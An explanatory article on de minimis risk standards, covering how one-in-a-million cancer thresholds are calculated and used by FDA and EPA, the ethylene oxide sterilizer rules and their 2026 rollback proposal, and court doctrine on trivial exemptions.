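# De minimis risk standards in regulation, law and engineering

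## What a de minimis standard is and how to read its numbers

A de minimis risk is one that a regulator, court or engineer treats as too small to justify attention. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Health and safety agencies borrowed it to deal with very small probabilities of harm, especially of cancer from chemicals and radiation. Engineers do something similar when they choose the largest flood or earthquake that a structure must withstand and set aside anything larger.

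*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, C. Whipple's chapter in a 1986 National Academies book on technological hazards, describes several uses of the de minimis idea. An agency can set its standard at the de minimis level or exempt whole classes of small risk from standards. It can also decline to enforce a rule, as a police officer does when ignoring a driver going one mile per hour over the speed limit.

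Many such standards are expressed as a number. *Risk de minimis*, an entry in the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) glossary, gives the usual level as a probability below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The entry gives no time period, so the figure could refer to a year or a lifetime, and the two readings differ by a factor of about seventy.

The law professor Matthew Adler gives a wider definition in *Why De Minimis?* (2007). He says a decision procedure contains a de minimis test whenever it requires an official to determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and makes the choice depend in some way on the answer. This definition covers flood and earthquake design as well as cancer risk. It does not specify what the official does next, which can vary a great deal even when the threshold is the same.

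### Cutoffs, limits and targets

A cutoff is a level below which the regulator ignores a risk. A limit is a level above which the regulator forbids a risk, whatever its benefits. A target is a level that a designer or programme aims for but may miss without breaking a rule.

One in a million has been used as a cutoff and proposed as a limit. Adler reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency's criteria for inactive waste sites require no clean-up where the extra lifetime cancer risk under "reasonable maximum exposure" is below one in a million. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill, considered by the US Congress around 1990, that would have immediately closed any factory that caused an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Ochert compares this with the four in a million chance that an aeroplane will land on one's head.

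*ALARP and Acceptable Risk*, a blog post on engineering practice, reproduces the criteria that one unnamed company gave its designers. They must never accept a risk above 5 in 10,000 fatalities a year, and must make every effort to reduce any risk between that level and one in a million a year to the lower figure. One in a million is both the company's target and its cutoff, since the required effort stops once a design reaches it. The British tolerability bands are structured similarly. A regulator's cutoff can also serve as a target because, as Whipple observed, it gives companies a level to aim at if they want to escape regulation.

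How a rule treats risks above the threshold matters as much as the threshold's value. The simplest procedure that Adler describes permits everything below the threshold and bans everything above it. Another permits risks below the threshold and requires a fuller analysis, perhaps of costs and benefits, for those above it. The US Clean Air Act takes this second approach to carcinogenic air pollutants. The agency must consider tighter emission standards if the lifetime risk to the most exposed person is above one in a million, but exceeding that threshold does not by itself trigger a ban. In other cases, the threshold determines which risks the analysis includes. An engineer who designs a levee for a given flood leaves the harm from larger floods out of the calculation.

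Someone who mistakes a cutoff for a limit will think a risk of three in a million is unlawful, when legally an official only has to look at it. The opposite error is to mistake a cutoff for a finding of safety. Whipple warned that a formal de minimis policy might seem to legitimise risks that agencies now permit only on pragmatic grounds.

### Per lifetime, per year, per hour

Teaching notes from Delaware, the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, give the level that US agencies frequently use as a one in a million increase in risk over a 70-year lifetime. The company's criteria above use one in a million per year. To compare them, suppose that a person faces the same probability *p* of harm in each of *n* years. The probability of harm at some point in that period is

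1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

which for small *p* is very nearly *n* times *p*. One in a million per lifetime therefore comes to about 1.4 in 100 million per year, and one in a million per year to about 7 in 100,000 per lifetime, or 1 in 14,000.

| Standard as stated | Per year | Per 70-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per lifetime | 1.4 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2 million per year | 5 in 10 million | 3.5 in 100,000 |
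| 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million | 7 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 per year | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The second row is the safety goal US nuclear regulators set for the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to an average person living near a plant, which Adler translates into 1 in 2 million a year. It looks half as large as a standard of one in a million per lifetime, but over a lifetime it is thirty-five times as large. The last row is the "100-year flood", whose return period (the reciprocal of its annual probability) is 100 years. Multiplying by 70 no longer works for a probability this large, since it gives 70 per cent while the exact formula gives about 50.

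To convert a risk per hour or per event into a risk per year, the reader needs to know how many hours or events there are in a year. Aviation authorities use a figure of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is 3 in a million a year from each such condition. This is three times looser than one in a million a year, even though the hourly number is a thousand times smaller. Converting a risk per rocket launch or per shipment likewise requires the number of launches or shipments.

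### To whom, and from what

Individual risk is the probability that one specified person suffers harm, per year or per lifetime. Regulators specify the person by exposure. In Adler's survey of American practice, that person may be the most exposed individual, a consumer at the 90th percentile, a worker exposed to the substance for a whole career, or an average neighbour. A limit of one in a million is stricter when it applies to the most exposed individual than when it applies to the average one, because if the most exposed individual meets the limit, nearly everyone else faces a lower risk.

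The probability in a de minimis standard is usually an increase over a baseline risk. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of developing a cancer without some exposure and a 1.01 per cent chance with it, the standard applies to the difference, which is 1 in 10,000.

Population risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is the sum of the individual risks of everyone exposed. Whipple's example in the National Academies chapter holds individual risk fixed at one in a million per year. Among 1,000 people, that means 0.001 expected deaths a year, or one death in a thousand years. Across the whole US population, then 230 million, it means 230 deaths a year. A rule based only on individual risk treats the two cases alike, so *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* uses both measures in setting any de minimis level. Neither measure shows whether the deaths occur singly or together,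 so engineers use societal risk, the frequency of single accidents that kill many people at once.

A standard also applies to a single source of risk, such as one chemical, one plant or one way a machine can fail. Risks that are each below the cutoff can add up to something well above it. Whipple thought this mattered little when a single substance reaches people through water, air and food, since one or two routes usually account for most of the risk and the total is unlikely to be more than a few times the largest. He was more concerned about the number of different substances. If drinking water held 300 chemicals, each with a cancer risk of 1 in 10 million a year, a cutoff at that level would exempt them all, and together they would give each drinker a lifetime risk of about 2 in 1,000. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found such strategies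 beneficial or innocuous in most instances, but warned that the actual level of risk can differ greatly from the nominal one. One remedy is to set the level for each source according to how many sources there are. According to the National Academies chapter, proposed de minimis levels for radiation are typically higher than those the US Food and Drug Administration considers for food additives, because there are far fewer sources of radiation than additives.

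### Why the absence of a safe dose creates the problem

For poisons that do not cause cancer, toxicologists have traditionally assumed a threshold, a dose that a given person can take without harm. Regulators start from the highest dose at which animals showed no adverse effect and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100. They can then be reasonably certain that nobody will be harmed, and they do not have to specify a tolerable number of deaths.

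The linear no-threshold model, used for radiation and many carcinogens, assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero: *R* = *kD*, where *R* is the extra probability of cancer, *D* is the dose, and *k* is a constant that scientists estimate mostly from much higher doses. Halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero removes it. The expected number of cancers in a population is *k* times the sum of everybody's doses, so spreading the same total dose over ten times as many people cuts the average person's risk to a tenth but doesn't change the expected number of cancers. Since zero exposure is seldom attainable, someone has to decide which risk is too small to matter. Whipple saw de minimis levels as policy thresholds that substitute for the scientific thresholds no longer available.

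The model is partly a policy choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it for its 1991 radiation rules while conceding that science had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the commission proposed in July 2026, explains that about 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, and a small excess is lost in the ordinary variation of that figure. By a rough calculation, even if researchers knew the 20 per cent baseline exactly, they would need a population of about 640 billion to distinguish an excess of one in a million from chance, using the common yardstick of two standard deviations.

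The 2026 proposal also shows what can happen when a rule sets a limit but no cutoff. The existing rules cap doses and also require licensees to keep doses below the cap "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In 2021 the commission defended this requirement, saying that it calls for reasonable measures and never for the lowest possible dose. The commission now objects that licensees cannot tell when they have done enough, and that many will spend far more to avert a unit of dose than its published valuation would justify. The proposal would replace ALARA with graded steps for managing doses below the limits. It would leave the dose limits unchanged and keep the linear no-threshold model but apply it more narrowly, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in early October 2026.

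### Four reasons for ignoring a small risk

One reason for de minimis standards is that agencies have more candidate substances than staff to study them, and a quick screen spares them the full analysis of cases that would probably come to nothing. Adler thinks this is the most promising defence of de minimis tests. Screening saves effort if the effort of screening a case is less than the share of cases removed multiplied by the effort of a full analysis. But a justification must also account for the screen's errors, because it will discard some cases that deserved action. Tossing a coin would take even less effort, as Adler points out, and so would a cutoff at a 1 in 10 risk of cancer. He finds no accepted method for telling which shortcuts save enough effort to justify their errors. Another motive for agencies is that a de minimis rule lets officials take practical account of cost where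 the statute forbids them to trade safety against money openly, as Whipple remarks in *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (National Academy of Engineering, 1986).

Others appeal to the limits of measurement. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed finding the exposure that is "beyond demonstrable effect" and ignoring anything below some fraction of it. For one common class of radiation, he put that exposure at 100 millirems a year and the cutoff at a tenth of it, but admitted that science could not settle the factor of ten. Adler rejects this argument as applied to regulators. A court needs evidence of causation to decide who caused a particular death, but a regulator acts before anyone has died. A large risk can also be hard to prove. If two polluters each impose a 1 in 10 risk of the same cancer on the same person, nobody may ever establish which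 polluter caused it.

Basing the cutoff on background risk instead of measurability changes it. Weinberg and a co-author argued in 1978 that people need not worry about a man-made exposure that is small compared with a natural one, since the human race has survived the natural one. For radiation, the co-author suggested using the standard deviation of the natural background, about 20 millirems a year, which is twice the figure Weinberg derived from measurability. The survival argument is weak support for either figure, because a species can survive indefinitely while a natural exposure kills some of its members every year. The number of those deaths does not determine whether additional ones are worth preventing.

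The remaining reason for ignoring a risk is that its probability is simply too low to count, regardless of how much attention it would take, the state of the evidence or the level of background risk. Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, describes de minimis risk management as using a threshold to separate bad outcomes that should be taken seriously from those one may legitimately ignore. He notes that people do much the same when they disregard the chance of a fatal car accident. Philosophers call the general proposal to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero in rational choice probability discounting. It conflicts with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which weights each outcome by its probability and, as Adler shows, has no threshold below which a probability can be ignored. If an outcome has probability *p* and would make things worse by an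 amount *L*, ignoring it misstates the value of an option by *p* times *L*. With *p* at 1 in 10 million, the error is a ten-millionth of a death when one life is at stake and a tenth of a death when a million are.

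## How a one-in-a-million cancer risk is calculated and used

A cancer risk of one in a million is too small to observe, so agencies calculate it. They start from much larger risks, observed in animals given high doses or in workers who breathed a chemical for years, and work out how much risk each unit of dose adds. They then multiply that figure by the dose that people near a plant or waste site receive.

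### From high doses to a risk per unit of dose

In a standard animal test, a laboratory gives groups of about 50 rats or mice different doses of a chemical for two years and counts the tumours. If none of 50 untreated animals develops a certain tumour, about five of the 50 treated ones must develop it before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The smallest risk the test can detect is therefore about 1 in 10, but the agency wants to know the dose that gives a risk 100,000 times smaller.

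The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fits a curve to the tumour counts and finds the dose that adds a small but observable risk, often 10 per cent. Because this estimate is uncertain, the agency uses the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. It then draws a straight line from this point down to zero, as the linear no-threshold model requires, unless evidence about how the chemical causes cancer supports another shape. The slope of the line is the chemical's slope factor, the extra lifetime risk per unit of daily dose.

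If the lower end of the interval is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the slope factor is 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02 per milligram per kilogram a day. The dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is then 0.000001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram a day. For chemicals in air, agencies use a unit risk, which is the extra lifetime risk from breathing air that contains one microgram of the chemical per cubic metre throughout life.

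Several of these steps deliberately raise the estimate. EPA normally assumes that people are more sensitive than rats, kilogram for kilogram. When tests disagree, it tends to rely on the species, sex and type of tumour that show the greatest effect. Using the end of the confidence interval that gives the higher risk raises the estimate further, and so does assuming a straight line if the body can repair the damage from low doses. EPA therefore describes the result as a plausible upper bound, and says that the true risk is probably lower and could be zero.

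Studies of workers avoid the need to extrapolate from animals to humans, but researchers must reconstruct what the workers breathed decades earlier. The workers' exposures were also usually far higher than those of people living near the plant, so researchers must still extrapolate to low doses.

### A worked example

Ethylene oxide gas sterilizes about half of the medical devices used in the United States. It suits devices that heat or moisture would damage. Breathing it for years raises the risk of breast cancer and of cancers of the white blood cells. EPA's current toxicity value, from its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 2016, is based on a long-running study of more than 18,000 workers at plants that used the gas.

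From the cancers among those workers, EPA derived a unit risk of 0.003 per microgram per cubic metre. Because ethylene oxide damages DNA, the agency then assumed that children are more sensitive than adults, by a factor of ten before the age of two and of three from two to sixteen. Averaged over a 70-year life, the adjustment is

(2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) ÷ 70 ≈ 1.66,

which raises the unit risk to about 0.005.

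Next, engineers estimate exposure. They feed a plant's emissions, vent heights and local weather records into a dispersion model, which calculates the average concentration of the gas at each nearby home. If the highest average is 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, the lifetime risk to the most exposed person is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. To reduce this risk to one in a million, the plant would have to cut the concentration to 0.0002 micrograms per cubic metre.

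This figure assumes that someone breathes the air at that home day and night for 70 years. A person who lives there from age 30 to 60 has a risk of 0.003 × 0.02 × 30/70, or about 26 in a million, which is roughly a quarter of the 70-year figure.

Other assumptions make the estimate less cautious. When EPA reviewed the risk from sterilizers in 2006, commenters asked it to allow for new homes closer to the plants and for increases in emissions within existing permits. EPA declined, saying it could revisit the rule if the evidence warranted (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026). An estimate based on routine emissions can also be too low if there is an accident. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) reports that a faulty valve at a sterilizer near Richmond, Virginia, released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide in April 2026, more than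 the 400 pounds the plant's permit allows in a year.

The choice of toxicity value can affect the calculated risk far more than the assumptions about exposure. The comparison below applies four toxicity values to the same concentration, 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre.

| Toxicity value | Unit risk per microgram per cubic metre | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2016 | 0.005 | 1 in 10,000 |
| EPA, 2016, divided by five | 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 |
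| California EPA, used by the federal agency in 2006 | 0.000088 | 1 in 570,000 |
| Texas, 2020 | 0.0000023 | about 1 in 20 million |

The second row reflects a 2019 EPA memorandum on how much the agency's modelling choices had affected its result. EPA estimated that using another dose-response model that also fitted the data well could have lowered the value by a factor of up to two. Using the central estimate of the risk instead of the upper confidence limit could have lowered it by a factor of up to three, and making both changes by a factor of up to five. Texas regulators left out breast cancer and used a model with a much shallower slope at low exposures.

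Lipton and Joselow report that EPA researchers found ethylene oxide to be 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought. Comparing the 2016 value with the California figure gives both ends of that range, since the 2016 value is 34 times as large before the adjustment for childhood and 57 times as large after it. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about two thousand. EPA's range of benchmarks, from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million, spans only a factor of 100, so the estimated risk from the same air can be at the top of that range or well below the bottom, depending on which of the disputed toxicity values is used.

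### Where one in a million came from

In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, published a procedure for finding a dose of a carcinogen that they considered "virtually safe", with a target risk of 1 in 100 million. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took an interest because of a 1962 law on livestock drugs, such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. The law exempted animal drugs from the Delaney Clause, the ban on carcinogenic additives, if inspectors using an approved test found "no residue" of them in food.

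Whether meat had "no residue" depended on the test. As chemists learned to detect smaller quantities, they found drug residues in meat that had previously passed. FDA therefore had to specify how sensitive a test must be, and it used a cancer risk to do so. In July 1973 it proposed using Mantel and Bryan's procedure and their risk level of 1 in 100 million, which it called "an arbitrary but conservative level".

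FDA's final rule of February 1977 replaced the original figure with one in a million. Many commenters had argued that the original was unnecessarily strict, and the commissioner agreed that it restricted useful products without a substantial gain in public health. The agency called a risk of one in a million "of insignificant public health concern" and compared it with the average risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 a year. The cancer risk was for a lifetime, however, and over 70 years the accident risk comes to about 1 in 57, so using lifetime figures for both would have strengthened FDA's comparison. The comparison still could not show that one in a million was the right limit, since one in 100,000 would also have looked small beside the risk of driving.

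A court sent the 1977 rule back to FDA, and the agency's new proposal of March 1979 explained its choice of risk level at greater length. FDA reasoned that an acceptable risk should not significantly increase human cancer but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that farmers and food companies could use the drugs and additives that Congress meant to allow. Outsiders had proposed lifetime risks ranging from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20,000. FDA wrote that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and chose the stricter figure in the general interest of protecting health.

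These reasons do not explain why the level should be one in a million rather than 1 in 10,000. If a risk of 1 in 10,000 would not have significantly increased human cancer rates either, FDA's own criterion favoured it because it was the higher of the two. If it would have significantly increased them, FDA should have found it easy to reject. The agency chose between two round numbers out of a general preference for caution, and kept one in a million in the final rule of December 1987.

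Joseph Rodricks, who was an FDA scientist when the agency chose the one-in-a-million figure, credits it to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer until 1975. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), he writes that Hutt proposed the figure after long discussions and paired it with a linear model because several publications had shown that the Mantel-Bryan procedure could underestimate risk at low doses. The Federal Register shows a different order of events, since the 1977 rule still used the figure with the Mantel-Bryan procedure.

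The difference matters because the dose that a risk target permits depends on the model used to calculate it. Mantel and Bryan assumed that tolerance follows a bell-shaped distribution, so that risk falls faster and faster as the dose shrinks. If a dose gives tumours to 10 per cent of animals, their procedure divides it by about 21,000 to reach a risk of 1 in 100 million, and by about 3,000 to reach one in a million. A linear model divides it by 100,000 to reach one in a million. FDA's change of target in 1977 therefore raised the permitted dose about sevenfold, although it raised the permitted risk a hundredfold. The later move to a linear model more than reversed this increase, leaving the permitted dose at about a fifth of what Mantel and Bryan's original target would have allowed.

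Kenny Crump, in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018), traces the linear model to the realisation that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer, which made a threshold unlikely for chemicals that cause mutations. He adds that no regulator seems to have used the Mantel-Bryan procedure in its original form. The practice of choosing a round number as the target continued after the procedure was abandoned.

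### The two ends of EPA's range

EPA usually works with a range of cancer risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The upper end, 1 in 10,000, came from a dispute over vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told EPA to set standards for hazardous air pollutants that would protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". If a carcinogen has no safe dose, this could mean zero emissions and the closure of whole industries. EPA avoided this by basing its vinyl chloride standard on the best available technology, and in 1985 it withdrew a proposal to tighten the standard. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

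In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both the zero-emissions reading and EPA's approach. The judges held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, as the Supreme Court had said in its 1980 decision on workplace benzene, so EPA could permit some emissions of a carcinogen. But EPA first had to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone. It could consider cost and technical feasibility only afterward, when deciding how much further to cut emissions to provide the ample margin of safety.

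The court did not set a number for acceptable risk. In 1988 EPA asked for comments on four ways of defining it: case-by-case judgment, a limit on the expected number of cancers a year, an individual risk limit of 1 in 10,000, and an individual risk limit of 1 in a million. Its 1989 rule on benzene emissions combined elements of these in two steps.

In the first step, EPA presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person is acceptable. Other evidence can overcome the presumption, including the number of people exposed, the expected number of cancers and the uncertainty of the estimates. In the second step, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk no higher than about one in a million, and it can consider cost and feasibility. It can decline to require a further cut in emissions that would be very expensive and barely reduce the risk.

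Congress wrote this test into the Clean Air Act in 1990 by reference to the benzene rule. EPA must first set technology-based standards, which require the emission cuts that well-controlled plants have shown to be achievable. Within eight years it must then examine the remaining risk. The act's one-in-a-million trigger for considering tighter standards applies at this second stage. The same appeals court confirmed in 2008 that EPA need not bring the risk from every source down to one in a million.

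EPA uses the same range for abandoned waste sites under the Superfund programme but applies it differently. Under its 1990 regulations, an extra lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million is generally acceptable after a cleanup. Planners start at one in a million, the "point of departure", when other laws do not supply an adequate standard. They can then settle on a higher risk within the range because of cost, technical difficulty or uncertainty. Under 1991 guidance, EPA generally does not require action if the total cancer risk at a site is below 1 in 10,000 and the site poses no other significant hazard. A site with a risk of 1 in 20,000 may therefore need no cleanup, although EPA would start planning at a stricter level if another problem made a cleanup necessary.

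| Programme | Role of 1 in 10,000 | Role of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, residues of animal drugs | None | Limit and cutoff |
| EPA, hazardous air pollutants | Presumptive limit for the most exposed person | Target for as many people as possible, and cutoff for the duty to consider tighter standards |
| EPA, Superfund | Usual cutoff for taking action, and upper end of the acceptable range after cleanup | Target from which planning begins |

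Two programmes may use the same risk limit but assume different exposures. The air programme assumes that the most exposed person breathes the plant's emissions for 70 years. Superfund assessors typically assume that a resident is exposed for 350 days a year over about 26 years. At the same concentration of the same chemical, the Superfund method gives a much smaller risk, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 is looser under Superfund.

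### What agencies have actually permitted

The risk that remains once a rule is in force, called the residual risk, may differ from the benchmark that an agency aims at or presumes acceptable. In a 1995 survey of American health, safety and environmental policy, published in the journal *Risk*, March Sadowitz and John Graham found that the residual risks agencies had permitted differed by orders of magnitude between programmes and often exceeded one in a million.

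Some of the risks that regulators accept are well above EPA's range. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the workplace limit for benzene to one part per million in 1987, it estimated that a worker exposed at the new limit for 45 years would still have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying of leukaemia as a result. EPA advises homeowners to reduce radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, when it reaches a concentration with an estimated lifetime lung cancer risk of about 2 in 100, averaged over smokers and non-smokers. A one-in-a-million standard for radon would be impossible to meet, because radon in outdoor air already poses a far larger risk.

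The spread in the risk levels agencies accept undermines the claim that society has settled on one in a million as the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Agencies commonly use this level where it is cheap to reach, as with an additive that has substitutes, and depart from it when meeting it would close an industry or make houses uninhabitable. The spread does not by itself show that agencies were careless or inconsistent, because some statutes require an agency to consider whether industry can afford a control, and some exposures cost less to reduce than others.

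### Ethylene oxide and a revised estimate of risk

EPA's rules for ethylene oxide show how an agency may have to reconsider a risk it found acceptable when the science changes. EPA set its first standards for commercial sterilizers in 1994. In 2006 it reviewed the remaining risk, using the California toxicity value, and concluded that the standards already provided an ample margin of safety. It said further controls would, at best, reduce emissions and risk minimally "at a very high cost". In 2016 the agency adopted the IRIS value, and by 2022 it had identified 23 sterilizers whose emissions posed an elevated risk to people nearby, according to the Associated Press' *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical* (2026).

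Environmental groups sued EPA in 2022 because it was late with a separate review of pollution-control technology, which the act requires every eight years. The settlement required the agency to finish that review by March 2024 but did not mention the remaining cancer risk. EPA chose to reassess that risk anyway, using the 2016 value, and in 2024 issued a rule intended to cut emissions from nearly 90 sterilizers by about 90 per cent.

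Some of the new standards came from the technology review and others from the risk review. The risk-based standards were stricter for plants that used more gas. A plant using at least 30 tons a year, for example, had to remove 99.99 per cent of the ethylene oxide leaving its sterilization chambers. Plants using at least 100 pounds a year also had to measure their emissions continuously. EPA exempted smaller users from this requirement because it calculated that their risks would be acceptable even with no controls. A plant manager can tell whether the exemption applies from the amount of gas used, without modelling cancer risk.

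In March 2026 EPA proposed to rescind the risk-based standards and make continuous measurement optional, mainly on legal grounds. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as authorising only one review of the remaining risk, within eight years of the first technology standards. Congress expressly required the technology review to recur but set a single deadline for the risk review, and EPA infers that the difference was deliberate. EPA also argues that it had never completed a second risk review before 2024, and that repeating risk reviews at will would leave industry and the public without a settled outcome.

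In 2024 EPA had read the same text the opposite way, accepting that the act requires only one risk review but finding nothing that forbids another. The new reading also seems inconsistent with EPA's position in 2006, when it justified leaving future homes and higher emissions out of the assessment on the grounds that it could revisit the rule. EPA now says the 2006 statement referred to technology reviews, in which it can still consider danger by accepting a higher cost per ton to control a more toxic pollutant.

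Technology reviews are an imperfect substitute, because they begin with what controls can achieve and what they cost. Under the new interpretation, EPA would not reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even if a chemical were found to be fifty times as dangerous as once thought. In the worked example, EPA's 2006 method gives the most exposed neighbour a risk of 1 in 570,000, well within the agency's range. With the 2016 value, the same neighbour's risk is at the presumptive limit, and the risk to a neighbour breathing three times as much gas is well above it.

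EPA's second argument is that the science behind the 2016 value is too uncertain to support standards. The agency cites the 2019 memorandum on modelling choices, studies that appeared in 2025, and doubts about how much ethylene oxide people receive from tobacco smoke, background air and their own metabolism, which produces small amounts. Under a strictly linear model, gas from a sterilizer adds the same risk however much the body already produces. But the body's own production matters if it gives scientists reason to think that the true slope at low doses is shallower than the model assumes.

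EPA quantified a fivefold uncertainty in its 2016 unit risk, but even a fifth of that value is about eleven times the unit risk the agency used in 2006. EPA's Science Advisory Board had reviewed the assessment. Chemical companies argued for the Texas figure, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's use of its own value in *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA* in 2024. The court decided only that EPA had acted reasonably, so the agency can still change the value if it can justify doing so. So far it has asked for evidence but has not proposed a replacement.

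In a fact sheet on the proposal, EPA (2026) makes the policy argument that the 2024 rule threatens the supply of medical equipment, and says that ethylene oxide sterilizes 20 billion devices a year in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal EPA moves to roll back recent limits on ethylene oxide* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the change would save about $630 million over 20 years, which comes to roughly $350,000 a year for each plant. The trade association for medical device makers and the American Chemistry Council support the change.

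Opponents say that plants could have met the 2024 rule with existing technology and that hospitals were not at risk of losing sterile equipment. EPA's data partly support them. For the vents that clear gas from rooms where sterilized goods are aired, half of the facilities already removed 99.9 per cent of the ethylene oxide, and three-quarters removed 99.6 per cent. EPA proposes requiring 99.6 per cent for new vents of this kind at plants using at least 10 tons a year, so that new and existing vents can share equipment. This would let through four times as much gas, 0.4 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

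Health and environmental groups also object to the number of people affected. The American Lung Association called the proposal unacceptable, and the Union of Concerned Scientists calculated in *Trump Administration Rolls Back Safeguards Limiting Release of Cancer-Causing Air Pollutant* that nearly 14 million people live within five miles of a sterilizer. That figure doesn't account for how much gas each person breathes, so it cannot be converted into a number of cancers. Common Dreams' *Trump EPA Risks Health of Millions With Giveaway to Corporate Polluters* quotes Deena Tumeh of the environmental law group Earthjustice, who argues that EPA had already found effective and affordable controls and has no basis for repealing the rule.

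In July 2025 President Trump exempted 41 facilities from the 2024 rule for two years beyond its 2026 and 2027 deadlines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Those plants have the extra time whatever EPA decides about the rule, but they must still meet the older standards. Both the industry and environmental groups had challenged the rule in court, and the judges have put the cases on hold while EPA reconsiders it.

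In a notice of 1 May 2026, EPA extended the public comment period to 15 May. In mid-June its web page on ethylene oxide still listed the change as a proposal, and EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early October 2026. Until it does, the 2024 standards remain law for plants without an exemption.

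## When courts allow agencies to ignore trifles

The Clean Air Act sets a cancer risk below which EPA need not consider tighter standards. Most statutes set no such threshold, and many cover "any" substance or "any" activity without exception. An agency that exempts the smallest cases can therefore face a lawsuit for disobeying the statute. American courts often allow the exemption under the maxim *de minimis non curat lex* if the agency can show that the exempted cases are trivial.

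### From private disputes to agencies

Judges used the de minimis maxim to dismiss disputes too small for a court's time and to soften penalties for technical breaches. In *The Reward*, an English shipping case of 1818, Sir William Scott wrote that courts need not punish very slight irregularities with inflexible severity. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court allowed lower courts to disregard a few seconds or minutes of unpaid work beyond a shift.

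An agency's exemption has a wider effect, because it settles a whole class of cases in advance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears many challenges to federal rules. In 1968 it remarked that the de minimis maxim had a proper place in running government programmes, and in 1979 Judge Harold Leventhal developed that remark into a test.

Congress sometimes writes a de minimis exception into a statute. A 1981 law let EPA extend a steel company's clean-air deadlines only if the company had complied with its existing agreements or had committed only de minimis violations of them. The Justice Department's *Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act of 1981* (1981) gave the term its ordinary meaning of "negligible", so an official must still decide which violations are negligible.

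### Trivial gains and excessive costs

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit to build a large plant in an area with clean air. To get one, it must install the best available pollution controls and show how the plant will affect the local air. EPA exempted plants that would emit less than 50 tons of a pollutant a year. It expected about 2,400 applications from such plants, and argued that reviewing them would cost far more than the "relatively insignificant" cut in emissions was worth.

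The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979). Judge Leventhal wrote that an agency can usually exempt a class of cases when regulating them would "yield a gain of trivial or no value". The agency must prove that the gain is trivial. If regulation would do some real good, the agency cannot create an exemption merely because it thinks the cost is greater, unless the statute allows it to weigh the two.

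Suppose one rule would cost $50 million and prevent one death a year, while another would cost $10,000 and prevent no measurable harm. An agency could use the de minimis power to exempt companies from the second rule but not from the first, even if it thought the first rule's costs outweighed its benefits. EPA had defended its 50-ton exemption on the same grounds, arguing that regulating the exempted plants would bring too little benefit for the cost. The plants' combined emissions were not obviously trivial either, since 2,400 plants emitting just under 50 tons each would together emit nearly 120,000 tons a year. The court was more receptive to an industry complaint about traces of mercury from power stations, and suggested that EPA might be able to create an exemption for them.

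Leventhal also recognised exemptions based on administrative necessity, for an agency that lacks the money, time or staff to do everything a statute requires. The agency's burden of proof is especially heavy if it claims in advance that it will be unable to cope, and lighter if it only postpones regulating small cases until they add up to something larger.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish a trivial gain from an excessive cost, and Leventhal himself called the difference one of degree. Officials can hardly call a gain trivial without some idea of what it would cost, and the test does not specify how small the gain must be. But the test does bar an agency from conceding that a rule would save lives and then calling those lives de minimis because saving them is expensive.

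Agencies also lose this power if Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". Judge Stephen Williams, in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), described the test as virtually a presumption in favour of an exemption, but found the ban on carcinogenic colour additives rigid enough to rule one out. In 1996 the same court allowed EPA to exempt federal activities with trivial emissions from a statute that covered "any activity", so a sweeping word like "any" does not always make a statute rigid.

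### Molecules from a plastic bottle

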